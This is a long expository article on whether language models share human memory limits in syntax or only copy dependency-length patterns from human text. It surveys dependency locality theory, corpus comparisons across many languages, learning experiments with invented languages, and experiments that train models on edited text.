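# Do language models inherit human memory limits in syntax, or only reproduce their traces in text?

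## What is the question, and what would answer it?

In English, heavy noun phrase shift moves a long object to the end of its sentence. An object normally comes straight after its verb, as in *Maria returned the book on Friday*, and *Maria returned on Friday the book* sounds wrong to most speakers. The same order becomes acceptable when the object is longer, as in *Maria returned on Friday the book about volcanoes that her brother had lent her*, which is arguably easier to follow than the version ending with *on Friday*. Many linguists attribute this pattern, and others like it, to the limits of human memory.

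Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, show the same pattern. Futrell and Levy (2018), in *Do RNNs learn human-like abstract word order preferences?*, tested two models of an older design on forty sentences of this kind, each with a short and a long object, and asked English speakers to rate the same sentences. In both models and people, a longer object weakened the preference for the ordinary order, but on average the shifted order never became the favourite. Tur, Kamath and Reddy (2025), in *Language Models Largely Exhibit Human-like Constituent Ordering Preferences*, found much the same in newer models, whose preferences they compared with the judgements of 126 English speakers.

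Language models could resemble humans in syntax because both have limits on processing, or the resemblance could be only in their output. We need to know what a model does when it processes a sentence to tell which explanation is right.

### Next-word training and attention

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next (strictly, to every word or word piece in a fixed vocabulary). It is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, a program checks which word actually follows each passage and shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have made that word more probable. It repeats this across the whole training text, which for Meta's Llama 3 ran to as many as 15 trillion words. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, compare that with the 100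 million words, at most, that an English-speaking child has encountered by the age of twelve.

Pretraining rewards a model only for how closely its probabilities match the words people wrote, without any reference to grammar or memory. Developers usually then add post-training, which rewards correct or preferred answers instead, so the model's probabilities match human text less closely.

Virtually all current models use a design called the transformer (Millière, *Language Models as Models of Language*, 2024). A transformer turns each word into a list of numbers and revises that list in a fixed series of steps, called layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes in a weighted average of information from earlier words. In the sentence about Maria, the list for *lent* might be updated with a large weight on *brother* and almost none on *about*. Attention can cover tens of thousands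 of words, and millions in some models. Nothing within that span fades with time, and the network can reach the first word as directly as the most recent one, which is why Oh and Linzen call its short-term memory superhuman.

A network that can access every earlier word may still learn weights that favour recent ones, and much of the dispute is about whether this happens and why.

### Surprisal

Researchers usually read a model's preferences off its probabilities, by way of a quantity called surprisal:

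surprisal(word) = −log₂ p(word | preceding text)

Surprisal is measured in bits, and each halving of a word's probability adds one bit. If a model gives *tea* a probability of 1/4 after *She poured the*, and *gravel* a probability of 1/1024, the surprisal of *tea* is 2 bits and that of *gravel* is 10 bits.

The surprisal of a sentence is the sum of the surprisals of its words, so we can compare two word orders by subtraction. If the ordinary order totals 60 bits and the shifted order 63, the model assigns the ordinary order 2³, or eight, times the probability of the shifted one. Saying that a model "prefers" an order means only that it assigns that order a higher probability. In the larger of the two networks that Futrell and Levy tested, lengthening the object reduced the ordinary order's advantage by 4.0 bits, which is a factor of sixteen in the probability ratio.

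### Working memory and dependencies

Working memory is the limited human capacity to hold recent material in mind while processing what comes next. Psychologists test it with tasks that require storage and processing together, such as remembering a series of numbers while doing something distracting. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) treats the balance between storage and processing as the central feature of working memory.

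Sentences draw on this capacity because they contain dependencies, which are grammatical links between two words, such as a verb and its subject or object. Dependency length is the distance between the linked words. Counting rules vary; *STRUCTURALCOST* (Nusbaumer, de-Dios-Flores and colleagues, 2026), a study of reading times, counts the words between them. By that rule, the long sentence about Maria in its ordinary order has one word between *returned* and *book* and ten between *returned* and *on*, for a total of eleven. In the shifted order, the counts are three and zero, for a total of three. With the short object, *the book*, both orders total three. The shift therefore saves eight words of distance when the object is long and none when the object is short, which is when speakers reject the shift.

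According to memory-based accounts, connecting a word to an earlier one takes more effort the further apart they are (integration cost), and errors are more likely when other words in memory resemble the one needed (interference). If speakers and writers avoid that effort, long connections between words, or dependencies, will be rarer in text than they would otherwise be. Linguists call this tendency dependency length minimisation.

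### Three hypotheses

One possibility is that the model has an inherited constraint, meaning that its own processing is limited in the way human memory is. This limit could come from training, even if it isn't part of the design. A network trained mostly on short dependencies might handle long ones badly and make errors like those people make.

The distribution-matching hypothesis is that a model puts long objects last because its training text does, much as it spells *colour* with or without a *u* depending on that text. Human memory limits shaped the text, but the model needs no such limit to reproduce the pattern.

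The remaining hypothesis is that the model has a locality bias of its own, a preference for nearby words that comes from architecture or training rather than from human memory. McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026), in *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, give the best reason to take it seriously. They trained GPT-2, a small transformer design from 2019, from scratch on artificial languages in which the nearest few symbols carry no information about the next one. The network learned every such language almost perfectly, but more slowly than control languages that arranged the same material in a local order, and the delay generally grew as the useful symbols moved further back. The training used no human text, so this bias cannot have come from people. DeBERTa, a model that fills in blanks using the words on both sides, showed no such delay. McInnerney and colleagues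 suggest that the bias may depend on predicting from left to right, though they note that the two networks differ in other ways.

That suggestion makes the boundary between the hypotheses less clear, because people also take in language one word at a time. If incremental prediction itself favours nearby words, models and people could share a bias that the models did not get from people and that a small memory did not cause in either.

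All three hypotheses predict that a model's ordinary English will favour short dependencies, so we cannot use that text to choose among them, however large the sample. The training text already favours short dependencies because people with human memories wrote it. A model with a human-like limit will produce similar sentences, but so will a model with no limit, because it is trained on that text. If a model has a locality bias of its own, the bias and the training text both push it towards short dependencies. The hypotheses can also be true together, in different proportions, so a good test may have to measure how much each contributes.

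### Text, probabilities and computation

A model can resemble people in the text it generates, the probabilities it assigns to words, or its internal computation. Evidence about one of these does not necessarily apply to the others.

In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) mainly study text, counting long dependencies and other hard-to-read constructions in what current models write. The heavy-object experiments measure probabilities, which reveal more because a model assigns a probability even to sentences it would almost never produce. Neither text nor probabilities show how the model arrived at its output.

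Two transformers can assign similar probabilities to words but compute them differently. Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, compared GPT-2 with Pythia-160M, a transformer of similar size, on the endings of about three thousand sentences. The two models' final probabilities correlated at 0.92. The researchers also read off a provisional prediction after each layer. In GPT-2, the probabilities of the words that people had supplied changed sharply at the last step, whereas in Pythia they rose gradually from layer to layer. Agreement between a transformer and a person is therefore weak evidence that they share a mechanism.

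Internal processing in models and humans can still be compared directly. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, tracked how predictions developed across layers in 20 models. They found that these measures improved predictions of human accuracy and response behaviour beyond what the final output achieved. They used tasks such as recalling capital cities and judging syllogisms, so the result is not yet evidence about memory for syntax.

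### Prediction and effort

Surprisal measures how improbable a word was, not how much computation a standard transformer spent on it. Moosa, Lohit and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers* that most large language models spend a fixed amount of computation on each word piece, although some are far harder to predict than others. In a standard transformer, predictable and improbable words pass through the same layers. The amount of computation grows with the length of the preceding text, but not with the difficulty of the word.

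Some models do vary how much computation they use. *Mixture-of-Depths* (2024) describes a transformer that learns to send only some words through a given layer's full computation, and a model that writes out its reasoning uses more computation by producing more words. Even when the amount of computation is fixed, a network may reach its answer in an earlier or later layer. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) gave models puzzles about family relations and found that some larger ones reached plausible answers in fewer layers when the puzzle was easier. They describe the evidence for this in ordinary pretrained models as limited, and the remaining layers still run after a model has reached an answer.

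Linking surprisal to human difficulty therefore requires an added assumption. Surprisal theory explicitly assumes that the effort needed to read a word increases linearly with the word's surprisal. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) explains that this is a theory about the goal of human sentence processing and is neutral about the mechanism.

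Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, shows that under mild conditions, for any pattern of reading difficulty, there is a language model whose surprisal matches it. If d is the difficulty of a word in its context, the model gives each word a probability proportional to e^(−d). Its surprisal then equals the difficulty, up to a scaling factor and a constant for each context. A good fit is therefore weak evidence for a model unless there is an independent reason to choose it, which Cotterell suggests could come from a separate account of the reader's memory or goals. So a match between a model's surprisal and human reading times is not by itself evidence that the model has a human-like memory limit.

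### Five tests

A useful test has to use cases where human memory limits and human text predict different results, or look for a property that a model would not get from matching the text. The table gives each hypothesis's predictions in their simplest form.

| Test | Inherited constraint | Distribution matching | Locality bias of the model's own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering the training text | Some preference for short dependencies survives when the text no longer supports it | The preference follows the text, and reverses if the text is reversed | Some preference survives, as with an inherited constraint |
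| Unnatural languages | Languages with long-distance patterns are harder to learn, and performance on them stays worse | Equally predictable languages are equally easy | Long-distance patterns take longer to learn; the effect varies with architecture and training |
| The size of difficulty effects | Surprisal at the end of a long dependency rises enough to account for the human slowdown | Surprisal rises only as far as the text makes the word less predictable | Surprisal may rise with distance, with no reason to match the human amount |
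| Building in a limit | Fit to human reading improves little, since the limit is already there | Fit improves, since the limit was missing | Fit improves if the added limit is more human-like than the existing bias |
| Changing the training goal | Long dependencies stay costly under the new goal | Human-like patterns fade once the goal stops rewarding them | The preference for nearby words stays; other human-like patterns may fade |

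Each row involves a practical difficulty. When altering the training text, which seems the cleanest test, it is easy to remove too little. Yao, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences*, studied the choice between *gave the dog a bone* and *gave a bone to the dog*, where English speakers tend to put the shorter phrase first. They trained small models on text in which they had balanced, reversed or deleted such sentences. A preference that remains after deletion could still come from the text, because English puts short phrases before long ones in many other constructions. So they also made versions of the text in which they reordered the parts of every sentence by length.

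Artificial languages remove human influence altogether, but they are very unlike English. Experiments that use them also need to distinguish how quickly a model learns from how well it eventually performs. Slow learning indicates a bias that training can overcome, while a lasting failure would look more like a limit.

Higher surprisal where human readers slow down is weak evidence that a model shares their memory limits. Long dependencies are uncommon in text, so a model that has only learned the statistics of text may also assign high surprisal to the word at the end of one. Nusbaumer and colleagues therefore examine the size of the slowdown. They estimate from the reading of ordinary stories how many milliseconds go with one bit of surprisal, apply that rate to sentences with a controlled distance between subject and verb, and compare the predicted slowdown with the observed one.

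Researchers usually build a memory limit into a language model by degrading its input or altering its parameters. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* objects that altering the parameters produces different models, which is like comparing people with different memory capacities when the aim was to observe one person under strain. If the limit doesn't improve the model's fit to human data, the result is also ambiguous, because the researchers may have added the wrong kind of limit.

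Clark and colleagues changed the training goal of a small model that could already write English. They trained it further to turn structured descriptions of events into sentences, with a penalty for length. If a processing limit forced the model's human-like choices, a new reward should not easily change them. The choices were largely between longer and shorter wordings, such as keeping or dropping an optional *that*, so the experiment tests how strongly human text shapes a model's style more directly than it tests memory for distant words.

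## Which word-order patterns are traced to human memory limits?

The distribution-matching hypothesis assumes that human memory limits have affected human text. In nearly every language they have examined, linguists have found that dependency lengths in large collections of sentences are shorter than chance would produce. It is harder to establish whether memory is the cause, because dependency lengths don't directly measure memory.

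### Dependency locality theory

The usual starting point is the work of Edward Gibson, a cognitive scientist at MIT. *Linguistic complexity* (Gibson, 1998) splits the memory demands of a sentence into two parts. One is storage cost, the effort of keeping track of what the sentence still needs, which Gibson measured as the number of syntactic categories required to complete it grammatically. After *The administrator who the nurse*, a reader is still waiting for at least two verbs, one for the nurse and one for the administrator.

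The second is integration cost, for which Gibson measured distance by counting the new people, things or events that the words in between introduce. The theory had its present name, dependency locality theory, by 2002 (Warren and Gibson, 2002).

Distance should matter because readers have to hold the earlier word in working memory until its partner arrives. Meanwhile, its memory trace decays and other words interfere with it, so retrieving it becomes slower and less reliable. Speakers have a similar problem, since they may forget exactly what they said at the start of a long sentence. The linguist John Hawkins instead explained the effect of distance by search time. If readers search outwards from each new word for the word it belongs with, they find a nearby partner sooner.

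Grodner and Gibson (2005) tested the effect of distance in two experiments in which people read at their own pace. Some of their sentences began as follows:

- *The administrator who the nurse supervised …*
- *The administrator who the nurse from the clinic supervised …*
- *The administrator who the nurse who was from the clinic supervised …*

Reading times at and just after *supervised* increased as the number of words separating it from *administrator* rose from three to six to eight. Grodner and Gibson argued that accounts based purely on a reader's experience of language do not easily explain this increase.

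But extra distance does not always slow people down. When a clause ends in its verb, readers sometimes read the verb faster if more words precede it, probably because those words make it easier to predict. Surprisal theory explains this speed-up, but in its ordinary form it does not predict the slowdown on *supervised*. So distance is at best one source of difficulty among several, though Gibson (2025), in *Syntax*, still traces many effects in reading and brain activity to it.

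### Counting one sentence

Corpus researchers generally count words instead of Gibson's new people, things and events. Futrell, Levy and Gibson (2020), in *Dependency locality as an explanatory principle for word order*, say they do this for convenience, but the various measures correlate closely. They count neighbouring words as one apart, so each dependency is one longer than it would be under the method in the earlier example about Maria, which counted neighbours as zero apart.

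English speakers can put the *out* of *throw out* before or after the object:

| Sentence | *threw* to *out* | *threw* to *trash* | Other links | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John threw out the trash | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| John threw the trash out | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| John threw out the trash sitting in the kitchen | 1 | 3 | 7 | 11 |
| John threw the trash sitting in the kitchen out | 7 | 2 | 7 | 16 |

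Leaving *out* until the end adds one word of distance when the object is short and five when it is long. *Large-scale evidence of dependency length minimization in 37 languages* (Futrell, Mahowald and Gibson, 2015) notes that, in sentences like these, English speakers find the two orders about equally natural when the object is short, but typically prefer *out* before the object when it is long.

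### What short dependencies could explain

In a dependency, the head is the governing word and the dependent is the word that modifies or completes it. In *read the book*, *read* is the head of *book*, and *book* is the head of *the*. A preference for short dependencies could explain several patterns that recur across unrelated languages.

One pattern is that the words of a phrase stay together. *He read the book quickly* has a total dependency length of 7, while *He read the quickly book*, which splits the phrase, has 8. If you draw each dependency as an arc above the sentence, the arcs cross only in the split version. Crossing arcs are rare in every language that linguists have studied at scale.

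Languages also tend to be consistent about whether heads come first. English puts verbs before objects and prepositions before nouns, whereas Japanese reverses both orders. In *walked to school*, each word is next to its head, so the distances add up to 2. Mixing the two systems gives *walked school to*, where they add up to 3. The exceptions are typically very short dependents. For example, Spanish mostly puts heads first, but its articles come before the noun. The theory predicts such exceptions because a head with two dependents can be next to both only if one goes on each side.

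The heavy-object shift is another such pattern, along with its mirror image in verb-final languages.

All of these patterns have competing explanations. A grammar with one rule for head direction is simpler to learn than one with many, and a computer can analyse sentences faster if their arcs never cross. The theory also fails in some cases. *He read quickly the book* has a total dependency length of 6, one less than the normal *He read the book quickly*, but English speakers reject it.

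### Corpora and random baselines

Researchers need a baseline to judge whether dependencies are short. In their study of 37 languages from ten families, Futrell and colleagues used sentences in which people had marked or corrected every dependency by hand. Most of the text was written prose, but the Japanese was conversation, and the Latin and Ancient Greek included a lot of poetry.

For each sentence, a program kept the dependencies and scrambled the word order. It took the main verb and its dependents, arranged them at random, and then did the same for each dependent in turn. This keeps phrases together but follows no other rule. The program made 100 scrambled versions of every sentence. The averages for sentences of twelve words give an idea of the result:

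| Language | Scrambled | Real | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 26.9 | 17.3 | 36% |
| English | 28.4 | 20.7 | 27% |
| Turkish | 26.8 | 23.7 | 12% |
| Latin | 28.2 | 26.5 | 6% |

Real sentences had shorter dependencies than scrambled ones in all 37 languages, and the gap was larger for longer sentences. Few languages came close to the shortest possible total dependency length, as expected if word order also serves other purposes.

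No language orders its words at random, so a free scramble is a weak baseline. The researchers therefore added a baseline with consistent rules. For each sentence, the program gave every type of dependency a random weight between −1 and 1, with the head at 0, and sorted the words by weight. All subjects in that sentence might then follow their verbs and all adjectives precede their nouns. These rules shortened the dependencies in the scrambled sentences, but those in the real sentences were still shorter on average in every language. The difference was statistically significant in all but Telugu, whose corpus was small and lacked long sentences.

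*Liberating language research from dogmas of the 20th century* objects that these baselines (2015) already contain effects of dependency length minimisation, which may itself be why phrases stay together and heads consistently fall on the same side of their dependents. If so, the study underestimates the total effect. That makes its positive result more convincing, but it also means that the percentages above don't measure how much memory matters.

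Haitao Liu's 2008 work on 20 languages preceded the study, and Futrell, Mahowald and Gibson acknowledged in a 2015 response to critics that they had failed to cite it. Liu compared real sentences with random dependency structures, so the real sentences could have had short dependencies because speakers chose simpler things to say. Keeping the structure fixed and changing only the word order rules out that explanation.

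The 2020 follow-up by Futrell and colleagues extended the method to 53 languages and six baselines, some of which allowed crossing dependencies or placed every head after its dependents. In every language, dependency length grew more slowly with sentence length in real text than in any baseline. A cruder test was whether most individual sentences had shorter dependency lengths than the average of their own scrambled versions. All 53 languages passed against the weakest baseline, and all but Latin, Ancient Greek, Uyghur and Northern Kurdish passed against the strongest. Metrical verse may explain the Latin and Ancient Greek results.

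### Verb-final languages

The best place for a long phrase, if dependencies are to stay short, depends on where the verb is. *Human Information Processing Shapes Language Change* (Fedzechkina, Chu and Jaeger, 2017) gives an example from two invented languages, translated here word for word, in which someone describes a Mountie who punches a hunter on a red stool.

With the verb last, one possible order is *mountie – red stool on hunter – punch*. The verb is five words from *mountie* and one from *hunter*, for a total of 6. Putting the long phrase first, as in *red stool on hunter – mountie – punch*, reduces the distances to one and two, for a total of 3. With the verb first, *punch – mountie – hunter on red stool* totals 3 and *punch – hunter on red stool – mountie* totals 6. In both languages the total is lower when the short phrase is next to the verb, which favors long before short in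 the verb-final language and short before long in the verb-initial one.

Japanese speakers tend to put long phrases first. This is some of the best evidence for the theory, because a simpler principle, such as leaving the difficult part until last, would predict that long phrases come last in every language, as they tend to in English.

Even so, verb-final languages appear to shorten dependencies less overall. In sentences of twenty words, the average dependency in the 2020 study was 2.84 words long in Korean and 2.61 in Turkish, compared with 2.10 in English and 1.88 in Italian. Futrell and colleagues consider this an unsolved puzzle but suggest a few explanations. People everywhere tend to mention familiar things before new ones, and familiar things usually need fewer words, so this works against long-before-short order. A verb is also easier to predict when it comes later. And verb-final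 languages often mark nouns with endings that show their role, which may make a distant noun easier to retrieve.

Some of the difference comes from measurement. Japanese has very similar syntax to Korean, but its average is only 2.26 because the Japanese corpus splits complex words into adjacent pieces. The gap between the two languages narrowed considerably when the researchers removed function words (grammatical words such as prepositions and articles).

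*The Grammar Does the Work* (Gerdes, 2026) reports a larger comparison, of 122 languages. (Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model, conceived the study and wrote the code and text, while Gerdes supplied prompts and checked the results.) The average length of dependencies between content words, such as nouns and verbs, was 2.88 words in languages that put objects after verbs and 2.80 in languages that put them before. These averages are close, but as a proportion of the length expected by chance, they were 0.41 for the first group and 0.55 for the second.

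Gerdes's explanation, that verb-final structure lowers the chance level and so leaves less room for improvement, can't be right, because the chance level here depends only on sentence length. The baseline shuffles all the words of a sentence, and two randomly placed words in a sentence of n words are on average (n + 1)/3 apart. With three words, for instance, the possible pairs are 1, 1 and 2 apart, which averages 4/3. A lower chance level therefore means shorter sentences, so at least part of the apparent difference between the groups may come from sentence length. The 2020 comparison avoids this problem by holding length fixed.

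### Learners who shorten dependencies

To test whether a preference for short dependencies changes a language, which corpus counts cannot show, Fedzechkina and colleagues taught two invented languages to monolingual English speakers. One put the verb first and the other put it last. Both allowed the subject and object in either order, and learners heard the two orders equally often.

During training the subject and object were either both short or both long, so nothing in the input linked length to order. On each of three days, learners then described new scenes, some of which required one long phrase and one short one. The researchers analysed sentences from the forty people who learned well enough, twenty for each language.

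Learners of the verb-first language put short phrases first, as English speakers do, while learners of the verb-final language put long phrases first. They also put the subject first in only 22% of sentences with two short phrases, although English speakers nearly always do so. Fedzechkina and colleagues suspect that this second difference from English has a different cause. The object had an ending that showed who was doing what to whom, and learners may have wanted that information early.

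If learners had no preference about length, their sentences with one long phrase would have averaged 4.5 words of distance, halfway between the totals of 3 and 6 in the Mountie example. By the third day, the average was 3.64 in the verb-final language and 4.09 in the verb-first one. In all, 28 of the 40 learners shortened their dependencies.

This experiment comes closest to direct evidence of cause. Neither copying the surface order of English nor the training input can explain the verb-final result. But English has unusually short dependencies, so the learners may have acquired an abstract preference for them from English and applied it to the new language. Fedzechkina and colleagues raise this possibility and propose testing speakers of German or Japanese. The experiment also did not vary or measure memory. It is stronger evidence for a preference for short dependencies than for any particular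 source of that preference.

### Information locality and the memory–surprisal trade-off

Dependency length treats all links alike, whether they connect a verb to its object or to an optional adverb. Information locality is a more general principle, under which difficulty arises when words that predict each other are far apart. We can measure how strongly two words, a and b, predict each other by comparing how often they occur together with how often they would by chance:

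strength of association = log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

Information locality is the principle that words that strongly predict each other tend to appear close together. If seeing one word makes the other eight times as likely, their association is 3 bits. Dependency locality is a special case, because heads and dependents usually predict each other well. The principle follows from lossy-context surprisal, a theory in which readers predict each word from an imperfect memory of the preceding words.

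Information locality correctly predicts the order of several adjectives before a noun, where dependency length makes no prediction because the adjectives all depend on the same word. It may also explain why English speakers reject *He read quickly the book*. If verbs and objects predict each other more strongly than verbs and adverbs do, the benefit of keeping the object close to the verb could outweigh an extra word of total distance.

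Michael Hahn, Judith Degen and Richard Futrell have developed a related idea, the memory–surprisal trade-off. Listeners who remember more of a sentence can predict the next word better, so more memory can lower surprisal. How much memory this takes depends on how far back the useful information is. A bit of information from the previous word has to be held for only one step, but a bit from five words back has to be held for five, and so takes up five times as much memory over the course of the sentence. Listeners therefore need less memory to reach the same surprisal in a language that keeps useful information recent. In corpora of 54 languages, the researchers found that real word orders generally allowed a better trade-off than artificial alternatives.

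These accounts apply to any system that predicts words in sequence and has a limited capacity to carry information forward, so very little in them is specific to human memory. If they are correct, short dependencies are evidence that the people who shaped the language had some such limit, but not evidence of decay or interference specifically.

Grammars can have short dependencies even when they are not optimised for them. *Universals of word order reflect optimization of grammars for efficient communication* describes artificial grammars that a computer optimised so that words were predictable and listeners could recover the sentence structure. All of them had shorter dependencies than the baselines. This suggests that efficient communication might produce the pattern without a separate pressure from memory. However, the researchers used neural networks to estimate efficiency, and any locality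 bias in those networks could have affected the result.

### Grammar or live processing

Memory limits could lead speakers to choose, from the orders their language allows, those with shorter dependencies. Or they could have influenced earlier generations in the same way, and those speakers' choices then became rules of grammar. Modern speakers would then follow the rules whether or not they found the longer dependencies difficult.

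Futrell and colleagues (2020) tried to separate the two. For each language, they used the corpus to build a statistical model of how each kind of head arranges its immediate dependents, which could then reorder sentences in roughly grammatical ways. For example, the English corpus contains the sentence *From the AP comes this story*, which has a total dependency length of 9. The model would usually reorder it as *This story comes from the AP*, which has a total of 6.

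That sentence is an exception. On average, dependencies were longest in random orders, shorter in the model's reorderings, and shortest in the sentences people wrote. This held in every language with enough data. Grammar therefore shortens dependencies, and people's choices among the permitted orders shorten them further.

The division between grammatical rules and speakers' choices is approximate. English speakers rated the best models' reorderings 3.8 out of 5 for acceptability on average, compared with 4.8 for the originals. Some of the supposedly grammatical reorderings were evidently ones that nobody would say, so part of the difference that the study attributes to choice may come from rules that the models missed. A choice also doesn't have to reflect a memory limit at that moment, because a person might put long objects last out of habit after hearing other people do it.

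Gómez-Rodríguez, Christiansen and Ferrer-i-Cancho (2019), in *Memory limitations are hidden in grammar*, argue that memory has affected even linguists' formal descriptions of grammar. Many linguists regard a grammar as an account of what speakers know, separate from the limits on how they use that knowledge. The researchers sampled about 16 billion artificial, wordless sentence structures, restricted only by the rules of various classes of grammar. In every class, once sentences were long enough, the average dependency was shorter than the chance value of (n + 1)/3. The reduction was generally greatest in the class with the tightest restrictions on crossing arcs.

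Mathematically, limiting crossings shortens dependencies, but it does not follow that languages came to limit crossings because of memory. If crossings are rare because people build up the meaning of a phrase before combining it with the rest of the sentence, dependencies will be short as a by-product. Earlier work had shown that minimising dependency length also removes most crossings, so the two properties would occur together whichever came first.

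Gerdes separates the effects of grammar and processing differently. Across the 122 languages, links to function words averaged 1.71 words and varied little, while links between content words averaged 2.87 and varied about twice as much. The function-word links were shorter in every language, and the difference remained after a change in the rules for marking dependencies. Gerdes interprets this as grammar placing function words next to their partners and processing pressures keeping other linked words close.

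The measurements are useful, but the interpretation goes too far. Rules also govern the order of content words. English speakers, for example, almost always have to put the subject before the verb. Some function words are also far from the words they link to. In Hindi, words that introduce subordinate clauses average more than six words from their partners. Gerdes finds that content-word links are on average 54% shorter than chance, but that baseline scatters the words of every phrase across the sentence, so the figure includes any shortening that comes from keeping phrases together. The 2020 study had already removed function words and compared the remaining words with stricter baselines. The effect persisted, which is better evidence that articles and prepositions don't account for the whole pattern.

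The evidence that languages favor short dependencies is therefore much stronger than the evidence for why they do. Long dependencies slow readers in controlled experiments, and learners tend to avoid them when free to choose, so memory limits during processing are a plausible source of preferences like *threw out the trash sitting in the kitchen*. These limits poorly explain why English speakers today reject *He read quickly the book*, which is short and easy to understand but breaks a rule they have learned. Memory limits may have helped create such rules centuries ago, but nobody has yet observed a preference like the one in Fedzechkina's experiment accumulate over generations until it became a rule.

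## Do language models prefer the same word orders, and where does the preference come from?

Language models trained on English usually put short phrases before long ones, as English speakers do. The heavy-object experiments are one example. To find the source of this preference, researchers have edited the training text to see whether the preference changes, and have trained networks on invented languages with no human text.

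### Short before long in English

In 2018, many of the best language models were recurrent neural networks. A recurrent network reads one word at a time and keeps a list of numbers, fixed in size, that summarises everything so far. The two that Futrell and Levy tested were LSTMs, recurrent networks with gates that control what stays in the summary. As well as heavy objects, they tested three other choices in English:

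- *gave up the habit* or *gave the habit up*
- *gave the woman the book* or *gave the book to the woman*
- *the woman's house* or *the house of the woman*

In each case, lengthening a phrase shifted both networks towards putting it later. The effect was largest for *gave up*, at 16.9 bits in the larger network and 7.8 bits in the smaller one.

Some of this preference can be learned from short strings of words. Futrell and Levy also tested a model that predicts each word from counts of five-word strings. It showed length effects in all three of these choices, though the effect for *gave up* was only 4.1 bits. Its effect for heavy objects was too small to distinguish from zero. The larger network had therefore learned something about length that such short strings don't capture.

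Futrell and Levy left open whether the networks had only learned the preference from text. A recurrent network compresses what it has read into a fixed-size summary, which has to lose information, so it might have a memory limit somewhat like a human one. Tur and colleagues found that transformers, which don't compress the text this way, also tend to put short phrases first. The preference therefore doesn't require that kind of memory loss.

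The models' preferences match people's only moderately. Tur and colleagues compared twelve models' rankings of sentence pairs with human raters' rankings of the same pairs. The correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, ranged from 0.26 to 0.65 for the *gave the woman the book* choice and from 0.13 to 0.43 for particles such as *up*. As the object grew longer, the models first shifted towards *looked up her question*, then partly back. If separating *looked* from *up* strained a limited memory, the preference should have kept growing or levelled off.

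Three of the models were tested both before and after post-training. In ten of the twelve comparisons, the post-trained version agreed less with people. This fits distribution matching, since post-training moves a model away from matching human text. But the evidence is weak, because post-training changes many things at once and the correlations measure overall agreement with people, not the effect of length alone.

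### Editing the training text

Filtered-corpus training is a more direct test. It works as follows:

1. Researchers choose a construction and a preference to study, such as short-before-long order after *gave*.
2. A parser, which is a program that labels the grammatical links in a sentence, searches the training text for every example.
3. The researchers delete those examples or replace them with sentences that carry no information about the preference.
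4. They train a new model from scratch on the edited text, and usually a second model of the same design on the original.
5. They give the models pairs of sentences that contain the missing construction and differ only in word order, then compare the probabilities.

If the preference disappears, the model must have learned it from the deleted sentences. If it remains, it could come from the model itself or from the remaining text, which linguists call indirect evidence.

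Researchers can separate these two sources with a counterfactual corpus, made by rewriting the rest of the language so that the pattern is missing or reversed.

### The dative study

Yao and colleagues used both methods to study the dative alternation, the choice between *gave the dog a bone* and *gave a bone to the dog*. In both phrases, the dog is the recipient and the bone is the theme.

The researchers trained transformers with 110 million parameters on about 88 million words from BabyLM, a collection roughly the size of a child's experience of language. They trained three models on each version of the text, each from a different random starting point. The models trained on ordinary text had reasonably human-like preferences. Across 155 verbs, the best of them had a correlation of 0.50 with people's preferences, compared with 0.59 for GPT-2, which was trained on far more text.

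The main test used 2,000 pairs of dative sentences. For each pair, Yao and colleagues calculated the model's preference for putting the recipient first, averaged per word because the version with *to* is longer. They then estimated how much this preference changed as the recipient became longer relative to the theme. In the table, negative numbers mean the model favoured putting the shorter phrase first.

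| Training text | Effect of length | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | −0.174 | Yes |
| Every dative appears in both orders | −0.081 | Yes |
| No datives | −0.048 | Yes |
| No verbs followed by two phrases of this general kind | −0.056 | Yes |
| Every dative appears in the opposite order | −0.012 | No |
| All sentences reordered, short phrases first | −0.064 | Yes |
| All sentences reordered, direction chosen at random | −0.017 | No |
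| All sentences reordered, long phrases first | 0.010 | No |
| All sentences reordered, long phrases first and heads last | 0.055 | Yes |

The first five rows show the effect of changing or removing particular constructions. Without any datives, the preference was much weaker but still there. Removing similar constructions, such as *sprayed the wall with paint*, made little further difference. Datives in the wrong order cancelled the preference without reversing it, presumably because the rest of English still supported it.

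A few missed datives could have spoiled this test, so the researchers read 4,000 sentences that their parser had classed as having none. They found one dative, which suggested that about 2,250 remained among nine million sentences. To offset these, they added the same number of datives in the unexpected order to the balanced and filtered versions.

The last four rows show tests of whether the remaining preference came from the rest of English. A program took the text without datives or similar constructions and sorted the dependents of every head by length. The sentence *He uses a fork to eat the green melon from the shop* is already in short-first order. With long phrases first and heads last, it becomes *the shop from the green melon to eat a fork he uses*.

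The models' short-first preference for datives changed steadily with the length order of the text they were trained on. When the rest of the language had no consistent length order, the models had no clear length preference for datives either. This is strong evidence for distribution matching, because a limit or bias strong enough to explain the ordinary preference should have produced it in these models too. Poor learning from reordered text does not alone explain the change, because models trained on long-first text predicted such text better than the random-order models predicted theirs, yet showed less of a short-first preference.

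The models may still have a small bias of their own. The long-first text erased the preference without clearly reversing it, although models that simply matched the text might be expected to reverse it. The preference reversed only when the text also put heads last.

In that last version of the text, the head comes last and the shortest phrase is next to it, which keeps dependencies short. If the models trained on it had learned a general rule of keeping linked words together, they should have put the short phrase next to *gave* in the English test sentences, before the long one. Instead they favoured long before short, as in their training text, even though this makes dependencies longer when the verb comes first. They seem to have learned a particular order rather than a general preference for short dependencies. But the models had only seen verbs at the end, so English datives must have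 been very unlike their training text, and this point needs a fairer test.

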